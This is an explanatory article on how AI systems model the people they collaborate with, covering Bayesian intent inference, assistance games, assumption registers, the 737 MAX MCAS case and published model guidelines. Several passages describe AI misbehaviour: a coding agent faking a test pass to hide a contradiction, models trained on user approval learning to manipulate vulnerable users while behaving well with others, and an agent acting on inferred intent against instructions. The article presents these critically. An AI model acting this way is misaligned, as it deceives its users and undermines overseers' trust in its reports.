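# Modelling the people an AI system works with, and coping when they behave differently than assumed

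## What an AI system has to know about the person it works with

In human-AI collaboration, an AI system does a task together with a person. Examples include a robot arm that hands over parts, a video game agent that plays on a human's team, and a language-model assistant that writes code on request. Such a system needs a model of what the person wants from the task and how they are likely to act, and designers can be wrong about either.

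Developers often ask coding assistants to fix a problem without saying what behaviour they want instead. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) gives "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" as a typical request. The developer might want the server to return an empty result, show an error message, or only write a line to a log, and any of these would stop the crash. In the paper's sample of 718 opening messages from real sessions with coding agents, 88% contained only a statement of the problem, alone or with a little context such as a link or a date. About 5% stated the behaviour the user wanted or the reason for wanting it.

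An assistant has to learn both what a person wants and how that person acts on it, including what they write down, what they leave out because it seems obvious, whether they will read a patch, and whether they will complain if it is wrong. The two are easy to confuse because the assistant sees only the actions. If a developer never mentions error messages, they may not care about them, or they may assume that any competent colleague would know they matter.

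An AI system can do much worse work when it doesn't know what the person wants. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 programming tasks built from paid freelance jobs. Each task opened with an incomplete request, and a language model played the client. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software on 6% of the tasks with no client contact, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The best performer, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking questions. When the researchers quizzed the models about requirements that the client had fully disclosed, the models still got 2.8% to 6.4% of them wrong, depending on the model.

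*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. Users pushed back on the agent's output in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%. The paper sorts users into types, including "expert nitpickers", who hold a stable goal and correct every detail, "vague requesters", who leave decisions to the agent, and "mind changers", who redirect the work midway. The same short message means different things from each type. When a vague requester omits a detail, they are leaving it to the agent, but a nitpicker who omits it may have a firm view and will voice it later.

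### The human model and the belief

Some notation makes the separation exact. Let θ stand for the person's values, meaning what they want from the joint task (for a single request, their intent). Let s stand for the situation: the code as it is now, the conversation up to this point, the position of a robot's arm. The *human model* is then a function

π_H(a | s, θ)

which gives the probability that the person takes action a in situation s if what they want is θ. An action can be a keystroke, a sentence, a shove on a robot's elbow or a decision to do nothing. The function describes behaviour and makes no claim about what goes on in anyone's head.

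The assistant cannot see θ, so it keeps a *belief* b(θ), a probability for each thing the person might want. Each time the person acts, Bayes' rule revises the belief:

b_new(θ) = b_old(θ) · π_H(a | s, θ) / Σ_θ′ b_old(θ′) · π_H(a | s, θ′)

Each candidate's new probability is its old probability multiplied by how likely the person would have been to act this way if they wanted that candidate, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

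*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or objected to a coding agent. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of them, and in 44.10% of those misreadings the prompt had left out something that mattered. In one misreading, a developer who wanted pages to click through asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly. To apply the rule to this case with invented figures, suppose an assistant starts out giving each reading a probability of 50%. Its human model has people who want clickable pages writing "pagination" 60% of the time, and people who want endless scrolling writing it 20% of the time. After the message, the belief in clickable pages is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. If the human model instead has both kinds of developer using the word 40% of the time,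 the message is no evidence for either reading, and the belief stays at 50%.

So the evidence about what someone wants is only as reliable as the assumption about how they act. The sum over θ′ is also a problem in practice, because nobody can list every intent a person could put into words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) approximates it by having a language model propose a handful of candidate intents and score how well each fits the conversation.

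### The assistance game

A belief does not yet tell the assistant what to do. For that, researchers use the *assistance game*, a formal game in which person and system share one reward but only the person knows what it is. Two papers introduced it under other names. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, called their version a hidden-goal Markov decision process, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the two-player version that most later work follows. It has these parts:

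- a set of states S, the situations the task can be in;
- two sets of actions, A^H for the human and A^R for the system (R for robot);
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), the probability of each next state after both have acted;
- a set Θ of possible values, and a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that both players receive;
- a starting distribution over states and values, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

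The game begins with a randomly drawn starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ. At every step, the human and the system both see the state, act, observe what the other did, and receive the same reward. The system therefore gains nothing by pursuing a goal of its own, but it gains a good deal by learning θ.

The definition can apply to quite different tasks. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AssistanceZero* that, for a programming job, θ could be the set of tests the finished code should pass. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate the game for language-model assistants. In their version, the state is a code base (or a room) plus the conversation, messages count as actions, and the reward subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading questions and typing answers.

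With two players the game is hard to solve, since the best move for each depends on the other's strategy. Designers usually cut the knot by fixing the human model. Once π_H is a given function, the person's choices become part of how the world responds to the system:

P(s′ | s, a^R, θ) = Σ_a π_H(a | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a, a^R)

The system is then the only decision-maker, and it can observe everything in its environment except θ. The value of θ is fixed, and the person's actions give information about it. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for planning with a hidden variable, and planners for it already exist. The system can judge an action by both what it achieves now and what the person's reaction will reveal about θ.

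Planning can still take a lot of computation. Fern and colleagues proved that the hidden-goal problem is PSPACE-complete even when the world is perfectly predictable, which means it has no known efficient general solution. The hard instances in their proof are unusual, though, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, with a fixed policy that "need not be optimal in any sense". This allows for any behaviour that someone can write down or learn, but they acknowledge that an assistant often starts without an accurate model of its user's policy or the probability of each goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the person as a player who also reasons about the system, and may therefore act to teach it.

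Their example has a person and a robot making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone with θ = 0.52 barely prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them, worth 1.04. If the person does the same here, a robot that starts with every θ equally likely and assumes the person chooses as if working alone learns only that θ exceeds one half. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this person. If the person had instead made one of each, the two items would have been worth 0.04 less, but a robot that interpreted the choice as a sign of near indifference would have made 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers who assume expert demonstrations should expect users to violate that assumption, because users want the system to learn.

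### Uncertainty about values, about parameters and about fit

A solution to the POMDP is optimal for the person that π_H describes, but it may not work well for the actual user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore tested their assistant on simulated users who differed from its internal user model.

Some uncertainty would remain even if the human model were exact. The assistant might know exactly how both kinds of developer write and still not know which kind sent the message. This is uncertainty about values, which Bayes' rule is well suited to handle and more observation usually reduces.

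Uncertainty about parameters arises when the model has the right form but the wrong settings. Many human models assume Boltzmann-rational choice, in which people pick better options more often than worse ones, and a number β sets how reliably they do so. A hurried person has a lower β than a careful one. The system does not have to fix β in advance. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), where θ describes the person's objective, and updates both from the same human input.

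An AI system can also be uncertain about fit, meaning whether any setting of its model describes this person. Bobu and colleagues imagine someone pushing down on a robot's arm because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things a person might care about does not include distance from the table. An ordinary Bayesian learner will treat the push as evidence for whichever listed hypothesis explains it least badly, because probabilities over a list add up to one whether or not the truth is on the list. Bobu and colleagues note that such methods consider which hypothesis is correct but never whether any of them is. The pagination example has the same problem. If the developer wanted the server to send its data in batches and did not care how the page looked, the system has given 75% probability to a wrong answer, clickable pages.

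Using the wrong type of model for a person tends to do more damage than using the right type with the wrong parameters. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness or excessive optimism, and measured how well a learner recovered their values. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy but unbiased choice. The learner that assumed unbiased choice could even do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its starting belief. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because the larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the learner that assumes unbiased choice infers that the larger reward cannot be worth much more. The study used simulations because nobody can look up a real person's true θ to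 check the answer, so its results show that this harm is possible but not how often it occurs among real users.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports a similar reversal for simulated people who are still learning which options are most rewarding. An assistant that ignored the learning could leave them worse off than no assistant at all. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a human model can be close to the truth, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, and still produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred values. It also proves that under fairly mild assumptions about the person's true behaviour, which a particular person may not satisfy, the error in the values grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model steadily lowers the largest possible error in the values.

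The system may also struggle to tell whether to adjust its model's parameters or whether the model doesn't fit the person. Bobu and colleagues note that someone who wants something missing from the system's list of hypotheses can look like someone who is a bit careless. The system needs much more input to tell them apart, because each action may fit some hypothesis even when no single hypothesis fits them all. Much of the field does not yet address this problem. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on systems that adapt to people and found that only 10 represented uncertainty about the human at all, mostly through coarse traits, self-reports or how much people relied on the system.

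### Why wrong expectations cost more in collaboration

A poor model of the other player does not always hurt performance. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In each, the system goes left or right, then the person does the same, and the two moves together determine the payoff.

In the competitive game, the person loses whatever the system gains. The system assumes the person will always reply in the most damaging way. On that assumption, the right-hand branch is worth 3, which is more than the left, so the system goes right. The person then blunders and the system gets 7, so its wrong assumption about the person leaves it better off than it expected.

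In the other game, both players receive the same payoff. The system assumes that the person will pick the best reply, so it goes left, where that reply would give both players 8. The person instead makes the wrong move and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

The difference does not depend on the particular numbers. Let u(x, y) be the system's payoff when it plays x and the person plays y. A competitive planner chooses x to maximise the minimum of u over y, so it gets at least its forecast of 3 however the person replies. A cooperative planner that trusts the person to play perfectly chooses x to maximise the maximum of u over y. Its forecast of 8 is therefore the most it can get, and the forecast sets no limit on how much less it gets if the person replies differently.

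A system with a realistic human model would choose differently. Suppose the right-hand branch is always worth 5. If the person finds the good reply with probability q, going left is worth 8q + 1(1 − q) on average, which exceeds 5 only if q is above 4/7, about 57%. Left is worth 7.3 with a partner who finds that reply nine times in ten but 4.5 with one who finds it half the time, so the system should go left with the first and right with the second. A coding assistant makes the same kind of bet when it submits a quick, risky patch and counts on the developer to test it.

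A plan that relies on assumptions about a person can fail even when the person makes no mistake. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and developed a private code in which the hint "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable. A human partner could reasonably take the hint at face value, and the plan would fail. Beating people at Go is therefore weak evidence that the same training would produce a good teammate. In Carroll and colleagues' own experiments with the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained only with other agents scored well together but generally scored lower with people.

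## Stating the assumptions about the person and the duties that follow

A single probability in a model of a person can rest on several unstated assumptions. A designer who assigns a high probability to "the developer reads the patch before merging it" is assuming things about that developer's attention, working day and knowledge of the code, but someone who inherits the system will see only the probability. Engineers handle this by keeping an assumption register, a written list of what a design takes for granted, with a plan for each item in case it is false.

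### Writing the register

An entry about a person starts with a checkable claim about what the person knows, notices, wants, can do, or will do in time. These claims need separate entries because they fail for different reasons. For example, a developer who has never heard of the staging server needs an explanation, while one who knows about it but missed a warning in 400 lines of output needs shorter output.

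"The user will review the change" is too vague to be useful. It combines the assumptions that the developer sees the change, has time to read it, understands the code and would object if it were wrong. "The developer opens every changed file before merging" is better because it can be checked in the agent's logs. The developer may still open a file without understanding it, so understanding needs its own entry.

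The entry should next list the ways the assumption could fail, including any that the system causes. For example, an agent that asks for approval forty times an hour gives its user a reason to approve without reading. The entry should also record the evidence for and against the assumption. For "Users will mention the behaviour they want if it matters", there is already evidence against it, since Kim and colleagues found that users rarely mention this in their opening messages.

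Finally, the designer writes down what the system must do if the assumption fails. This response has to work without the person's help, at least for a while. For example, if an entry covers users who don't answer, the fallback can't be to ask the user.

### Contracts that include a person

An assume-guarantee contract makes such an entry precise. Engineers use these contracts to design the parts of a system separately. Each part guarantees a result as long as its surroundings behave in a certain way. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) sets out the general theory. With a person in the loop, a contract can take the form "if the person does A within t seconds, the system guarantees G".

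Call a complete record of what the person and system do a *run*. Let M be the set of runs that can occur with this system, A the runs in which the person does their part in time, and G the runs in which the guaranteed result holds. The system meets the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, whenever the person does their part, the result follows. The formula puts no limit on the other runs. A coding agent could wipe the disk whenever its user took eleven minutes to answer a ten-minute question, and it would still meet the contract. Engineers can live with this gap when the other party is a piece of software that they can check against A. They can't check a developer in the same way, so the register needs a second condition, with F standing for the runs in which an acceptable fallback holds:

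M ∖ A ⊆ F

The two conditions together also restrict what the system may do while it waits. Until the deadline passes, the person could still answer or stay silent, so the system can only take steps that leave both G and F achievable. In practice, these are mostly steps it can undo.

Here are three entries for a coding agent, with invented time limits.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Contract | Fallback |
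|---|---|---|---|
| The developer will read and answer a warning before the agent deletes a database column. | They are in a meeting, or they approve out of habit. | If the developer types the column's name within 600 seconds, the agent makes a backup and deletes that column only. | The agent leaves the database alone, saves the command and continues with work that doesn't depend on it. |
| The developer wants empty input handled as it is in neighbouring functions. | They dislike how those functions work and were planning to change them. | The agent states its choice in the first line of its summary. If the developer objects within a day (86,400 seconds), the agent replaces that part and leaves the rest intact. | The agent keeps the choice in a separate, labelled commit, so that anyone can reverse it later. |
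| The developer can run the payment tests, for which the agent has no password. | They have no password either, or the test service is down. | If the developer runs the tests and posts the results within a day, the agent fixes every reported failure or withdraws the patch. | The agent labels the patch untested and doesn't merge it. |

The entry about empty input is the hardest to monitor. If the deadline passes, the agent knows that nobody confirmed the deletion. But if the developer doesn't object to the choice about empty input, the agent can't tell whether they are happy with it or never saw it. The agent therefore has to keep the choice easy to find and reverse, even after a day without a response.

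A designer can strengthen a contract by assuming less of the person while guaranteeing at least as much. For example, if the agent ran the payment tests itself in a sandbox, the third entry would no longer depend on the developer's password.

### The pilot response that Boeing assumed

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots responding in a particular way. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the assessment while the crash investigations were still under way. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), concerns MCAS, a conventional automated control function that followed fixed rules and did not learn or keep a model of the pilot. The assumptions about the pilot were in Boeing's safety analysis.

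MCAS worked during manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

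Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted input and could counter it with ordinary control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls and would follow procedures memorised in training. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. On this basis it classified unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determined how much protection the equipment, procedures and training had to provide.

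Boeing tested the assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but reproduced only the stabiliser movement, not the sensor fault that could cause it. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and watched the nose drop. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

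Crews responded to this in different ways. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push with their switches, but only partly for the last few. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They noticed the pattern after several pushes, disconnected the electric stabiliser controls and landed safely. The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The switches then appear to have gone back to normal, and MCAS activated again shortly before impact.

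The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. Yet the Lion Air accident crew did much of what Boeing expected by repeatedly re-trimming the aircraft. Boeing had also expected pilots to recognise a continuous unwanted movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for one. But MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts, pausing after the pilots' corrections, which may have made the problem harder to recognise.

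The risk from such a design has two factors:

P(accident) ≈ P(fault) × P(no adequate response | fault)

Boeing's simulator tests could help estimate the second factor only for a fault that occurred without the other alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 crew in 100 fails to respond adequately when only the stabiliser moves, but 1 in 5 fails when the fault also sets off the alarms. An assessment based on the test without the alarms would underestimate the risk by a factor of 20, even if the fault probability were right. A register entry for the MAX would therefore have had to list everything else the crew would see and hear when they had to act.

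When it announced the report, the NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigations. It criticised the certification process, in which FAA guidance let manufacturers assume a pilot response but gave no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. Boeing revised MCAS to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once for each high reading, which made the aircraft less dependent on the crew's response.

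### What partners owe each other

A register lists the assumptions about a person that a system relies on. Philosophers and computer scientists who study joint action have worked out what partners can expect of each other. Designers can adopt their conclusions as requirements for how a system behaves without deciding whether software has intentions.

In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman describes three features of cooperation. Each partner responds to what the other intends and does, is committed to the joint activity, and is committed to supporting the other's part in it. He imagines two singers who intend to perform a duet, though neither would help if the other faltered. They may sing it well, but they are not fully cooperating. Bratman also requires the partners' detailed plans to fit together. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one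 plans to paint it all red and the other all blue, they have to resolve the conflict before they start. A coding agent that plans to rename a function the developer has promised to customers must likewise resolve the conflict with the developer before making the change.

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, derive a duty to communicate from their definition of a joint goal. Partners with such a goal stay committed to it until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A partner who discovers this first can stop pursuing the goal, but must then try to make its status known to the whole team, because the others will otherwise keep working towards something that has already happened or never will.

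For a coding agent, this means it has a duty to tell the developer when a task is done or can't be done. Suppose a developer asks it to make a failing test pass, and the agent finds that the test contradicts the specification. Writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer would hide the contradiction from the developer. The agent would also breach its duty if it stopped without saying why, or if it carried on after learning that a colleague had fixed the bug that morning.

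Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) apply this line of work to automation in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They call the agreement to work together a basic compact, and argue that partners must be able to predict and direct each other and must maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. MCAS was hard to direct. A pilot could reverse its movement, but the correction lasted only about five seconds if the sensor reading stayed high.

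Klein and colleagues point out that making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable. An assistant that keeps revising its beliefs about a developer may ask before editing a file on Monday, then edit the same file without asking on Thursday. The assistant may have good evidence for the change, but the developer can't plan around a change they don't know about.

One way to help is to show people what the agent is about to do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in the cooking game Overcooked in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*. Without changing the agents, they trained a separate model to forecast an agent's next three moves from the last ten steps of play, and drew the forecasts on the kitchen floor as arrows and icons. The 87 participants each played ten 80-second games, five with an agent trained alongside copies of itself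 and five with one trained alongside more varied partners. One group saw the forecasts, another saw random predictions and a third saw none.

The forecasts significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens. Random predictions didn't help, so the arrows alone can't explain the gain. Participants who saw the real forecasts also said they could better anticipate their partner, though they were no more satisfied with it. The forecasts' accuracy in games with people ranged from about 60% to 87%, depending on the agent and the kitchen.

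In the fifth kitchen, one player could fill the pots while the other served, and their paths hardly crossed. Wang and colleagues think this left little for the forecasts to improve. Everyone also played that kitchen last, so practice with the agents may have reduced the benefit further. A developer would learn very little from seeing a coding agent's next three keystrokes, so a list of the files it intends to change is probably a closer equivalent to the forecasts.

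The experiment suggests that designers can also use the register to decide what to tell the person. If they have assumed that the person knows what the agent will do next, they can often make this more likely to be true by telling the person.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tell models to read intent

Developers of language models publish some of their expectations about this kind of partnership. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions must understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. The new version names five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the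 others as harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

OpenAI asks its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users didn't anticipate. The passage also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with the model's. In OpenAI's example, a user may come to regret an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of regret as a decision the user has already made.

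The Spec also has new rules on evidence about intent. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a report from a German IT news site, describes several of them. A model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When a matter is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. An assumption register would record that the user's standing permission assumes the payee is the same, and that changed details are a sign it may not be.

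Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach to requests. Claude should interpret them neither too literally nor too liberally, and attend to the goal behind a request and to standards the user hasn't stated. Someone who asks for one bug fix probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants something fixed, it can voice its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can waste time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible, and be especially careful just before a destructive action.

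The two documents differ more in method than in what they ask for here. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give a model little help with hard cases. Both documents set out intended behaviour, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

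### Following the instruction or the inferred intent

Some cases are hard because an instruction conflicts with the apparent intent behind it. Suppose a developer tells an agent to delete everything in a folder of old test logs, and the folder also contains last week's customer invoices. The instruction covers the invoices, but the developer almost certainly doesn't want to lose them.

One reason for a system to follow instructions is predictability. People can plan around a system that does what they tell it, and when something goes wrong they can trace it to an instruction. Another reason is that the system infers intent from its model of the person, and even small errors in that model can badly distort the values it infers. A system that overrides instructions would then act on those errors against the person's express wishes.

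The usual reply is that many instructions have no literal meaning precise enough to follow. An agent that receives the server-crash request from the first section, for instance, must infer something before it can choose a patch. Defenders of instructions can accept this and still limit what inference is for. Let I be the set of actions that comply with the instruction, and U(a, θ) the value of action a to a person with values θ. The agent then chooses

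a* = argmax over a ∈ I of Σ_θ b(θ) · U(a, θ)

The agent uses inference to fill gaps in the instruction, but it must still act within the instruction. An agent that followed only inferred intent would maximise the same sum over all actions, so the two agents behave differently only when the action that looks best overall lies outside I. In that case, either the person has said something they didn't mean or the agent's belief is wrong, and the agent may not be able to tell which. This is a good time to ask the person, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules favour asking.

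The dispute is harder to settle when nobody is available to answer. A common compromise lets the agent hold back from an instructed action because of what it infers the person wants, but not take an uninstructed action for that reason. The agent could leave the invoices alone, but it couldn't move them to a better folder. This works well when waiting does little harm. But if an agent skips a nightly backup because it doubts the developer meant to include a large folder, and the disk fails the next morning, the backup can never be made. The agent therefore has to estimate the harm of waiting, which again depends on what it believes about the person.

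### Serving behaviour or endorsed values

Even a system that infers intent well has to decide which of a person's desires to serve. Someone may watch short videos until 1 a.m. every night and say every morning that they wish they hadn't. If an assistant learns only from their choices, it will infer that they value the videos highly and recommend more.

The case for relying on behaviour is that people have to give something up when they choose, but they can easily shade what they say to look better. Relying on behaviour also guards against paternalism, because a company that claims to know its users' true values better than their choices reveal them can use that claim to justify overruling those choices.

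The economist John Harsanyi argued the other side in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which their behaviour shows, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. On this view, a short-sighted or misinformed choice is poor evidence of what is good for the person who made it.

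Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object to this kind of reconstruction in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). Such reconstruction assumes that removing the errors from a person's choices will leave a consistent set of preferences, but they argue that psychology gives little reason to expect one. If they are right, an assistant that computes what its user "would want on reflection" may be supplying some of the answer itself. Choice data can't settle the matter, because a record of late-night viewing fits both a person who loves the videos and one who has trouble stopping.

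A partial solution is to let the person do the reflecting. An assistant can ask the viewer in the afternoon whether they want a limit at midnight, apply it if they agree, and let them cancel it. OpenAI's treatment of the angry email has the same structure. Anthropic similarly asks whether a person would endorse their reliance on Claude on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the answer changes if they have said they want to improve. Someone still has to decide whether the viewer's afternoon or midnight preference should prevail when they cancel the limit at 12:05. Letting them cancel respects their control, while a delay they agreed to in advance would protect their earlier plan.

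### Using a model of someone's biases against them

Chan and colleagues' simulations showed that an assistant needs a model of a person's biases to separate the person's mistakes from their values. The same model can also help a system exploit those biases.

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple experiments, then trained a second system against it to steer those choices. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the system decided when each would give a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both, so neither was better overall. By timing the rewards, it still got people to pick its target option about 70% of the time.

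The risk is built into the planning method from the first section, because the planner also uses the human model to predict how the person will react to each possible action by the system. If the model predicts that someone tends to accept the first option on a list, the planner will use this when ordering the list. The ordering should usually help the person if the planner's reward really is their θ, but if the reward is a stand-in such as clicks or approval, the planner is rewarded for putting whatever raises the stand-in at the top.

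Williams, Carroll and colleagues found language models doing something similar in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when just 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

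A system trained on approval can discover people's biases by trial and error, so refusing to model them would not remove the danger. It would also make the system worse at telling a mistake from a preference. A narrower safeguard is to record in the register what each bias model is for. An agent might use a model of forgetfulness to interpret a missing instruction or time a reminder, but it should never use it to let an unwanted subscription renew. Anthropic's constitution adds a test for cases the register doesn't cover: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The test is most useful against hidden influence and weaker against a well-chosen default, which can keep steering people even after they have read exactly how it works.

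## Choosing a model of how the person behaves

An entry such as "the developer opens every changed file" covers one action in one situation. To plan, a system needs π_H(a | s, θ) for every action and situation it might meet. Nobody can write all of that out by hand, so designers can derive the function from the person's goal, learn it from recordings, combine these two methods, or prompt a language model to act as the person.

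### Optimal and nearly optimal people

The simplest human model assumes that the person always takes the best action for their values. It needs a description of the task and a planning algorithm, but no data about people. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) tested such a model in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*. They had 190 online workers each play 30 rounds of a navigation game on an 8-by-8 grid alongside an AI agent, and told them which goal to reach. A model that assumed the shortest path predicted 44.6% of moves in the test data. A grid often has several equally short routes, so some of the misses may have been efficient moves that the model didn't predict.

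The optimal model also gives every suboptimal action a probability of zero. If the person makes one mistake, Bayes' rule then gives their real goal a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

The Boltzmann rule avoids the zeros:

P(a) ∝ exp(β·Q(a))

Q(a) is the value to the person of taking action a now and acting well afterwards, and β sets how reliably they choose the action with the higher value. Suppose two options are worth 2 and 1. At β = 0 the person picks at random and gets the better one 50% of the time. At β = 1 they get it e² / (e² + e), or 73%, of the time, and at β = 5 they get it 99% of the time.

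With two options, the rule depends only on β times the difference in value. Mistakes that lose a lot of value are therefore rarer than those that lose little. β also has no meaning apart from the units of reward, so a designer who switches from dollars to cents has to divide β by 100 to describe the same person.

The rule's predictions depend on how the designer counts options. At β = 1, adding a second option worth 1 lowers the predicted chance that the person chooses the better option from 73% to 58%, even if the new option is the old one under another name. A coding agent that listed forty wordings of the same unlikely request as separate options would overestimate the chance of receiving that request.

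A Boltzmann model requires Q for every action under every candidate θ, which in a long task means solving a planning problem for each θ. It also treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones, although people often repeat the same mistake.

### Models with named biases

A designer who knows how people tend to err can build the error into the model. Designers usually model short-sightedness with a low discount factor, γ. If someone's γ is 0.5, a reward of 10 that is five steps away is worth only 0.31 to them now, so skipping the work that leads to it can be their best choice.

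Risk aversion needs a different change. In a common model, a gain of x dollars is worth x^σ to the person. Offered a sure $50 or a 60% chance of $100, someone with σ = 1 takes the gamble, which pays $60 on average. For someone with σ = 0.5, the sure amount is worth 7.1 and the gamble 6, so they take the $50. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, modelled such choices with four parameters: risk preference, a distortion of small probabilities, and separate values of β for gains and losses. They left a separate parameter for loss aversion out of their main model because, when every outcome is a loss, someone who minds losses more looks the same as someone who chooses more consistently.

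These models have few parameters, so fitting them takes little data, and an expert can interpret the result. But the designer has to specify the right bias in advance. If a developer approves a patch because they are tired, fitting a parameter for short-sightedness or risk aversion to their approvals will give a misleading answer.

### Copying recorded behaviour

Behaviour cloning makes no assumption about why people act as they do. The designer records situations, goals and actions, and trains a network to give the recorded actions a high probability. Yu and colleagues trained a clone on about 136,000 decisions by 152 workers, and it predicted 79.0% of moves by workers who were not in the training data. The clone still worked when the task changed in a later experiment, where players chose their own goals while watching the AI agent, but its accuracy fell to 73.2%.

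A clone can also drift when it acts for many steps in a row. One odd move takes it into a situation that few recordings cover, where its next move is likely to be even odder.

Planning can correct some of this. A simple way to combine the two is to multiply the clone's probability by the Boltzmann term:

P(a) ∝ π_clone(a) · exp(β·Q(a))

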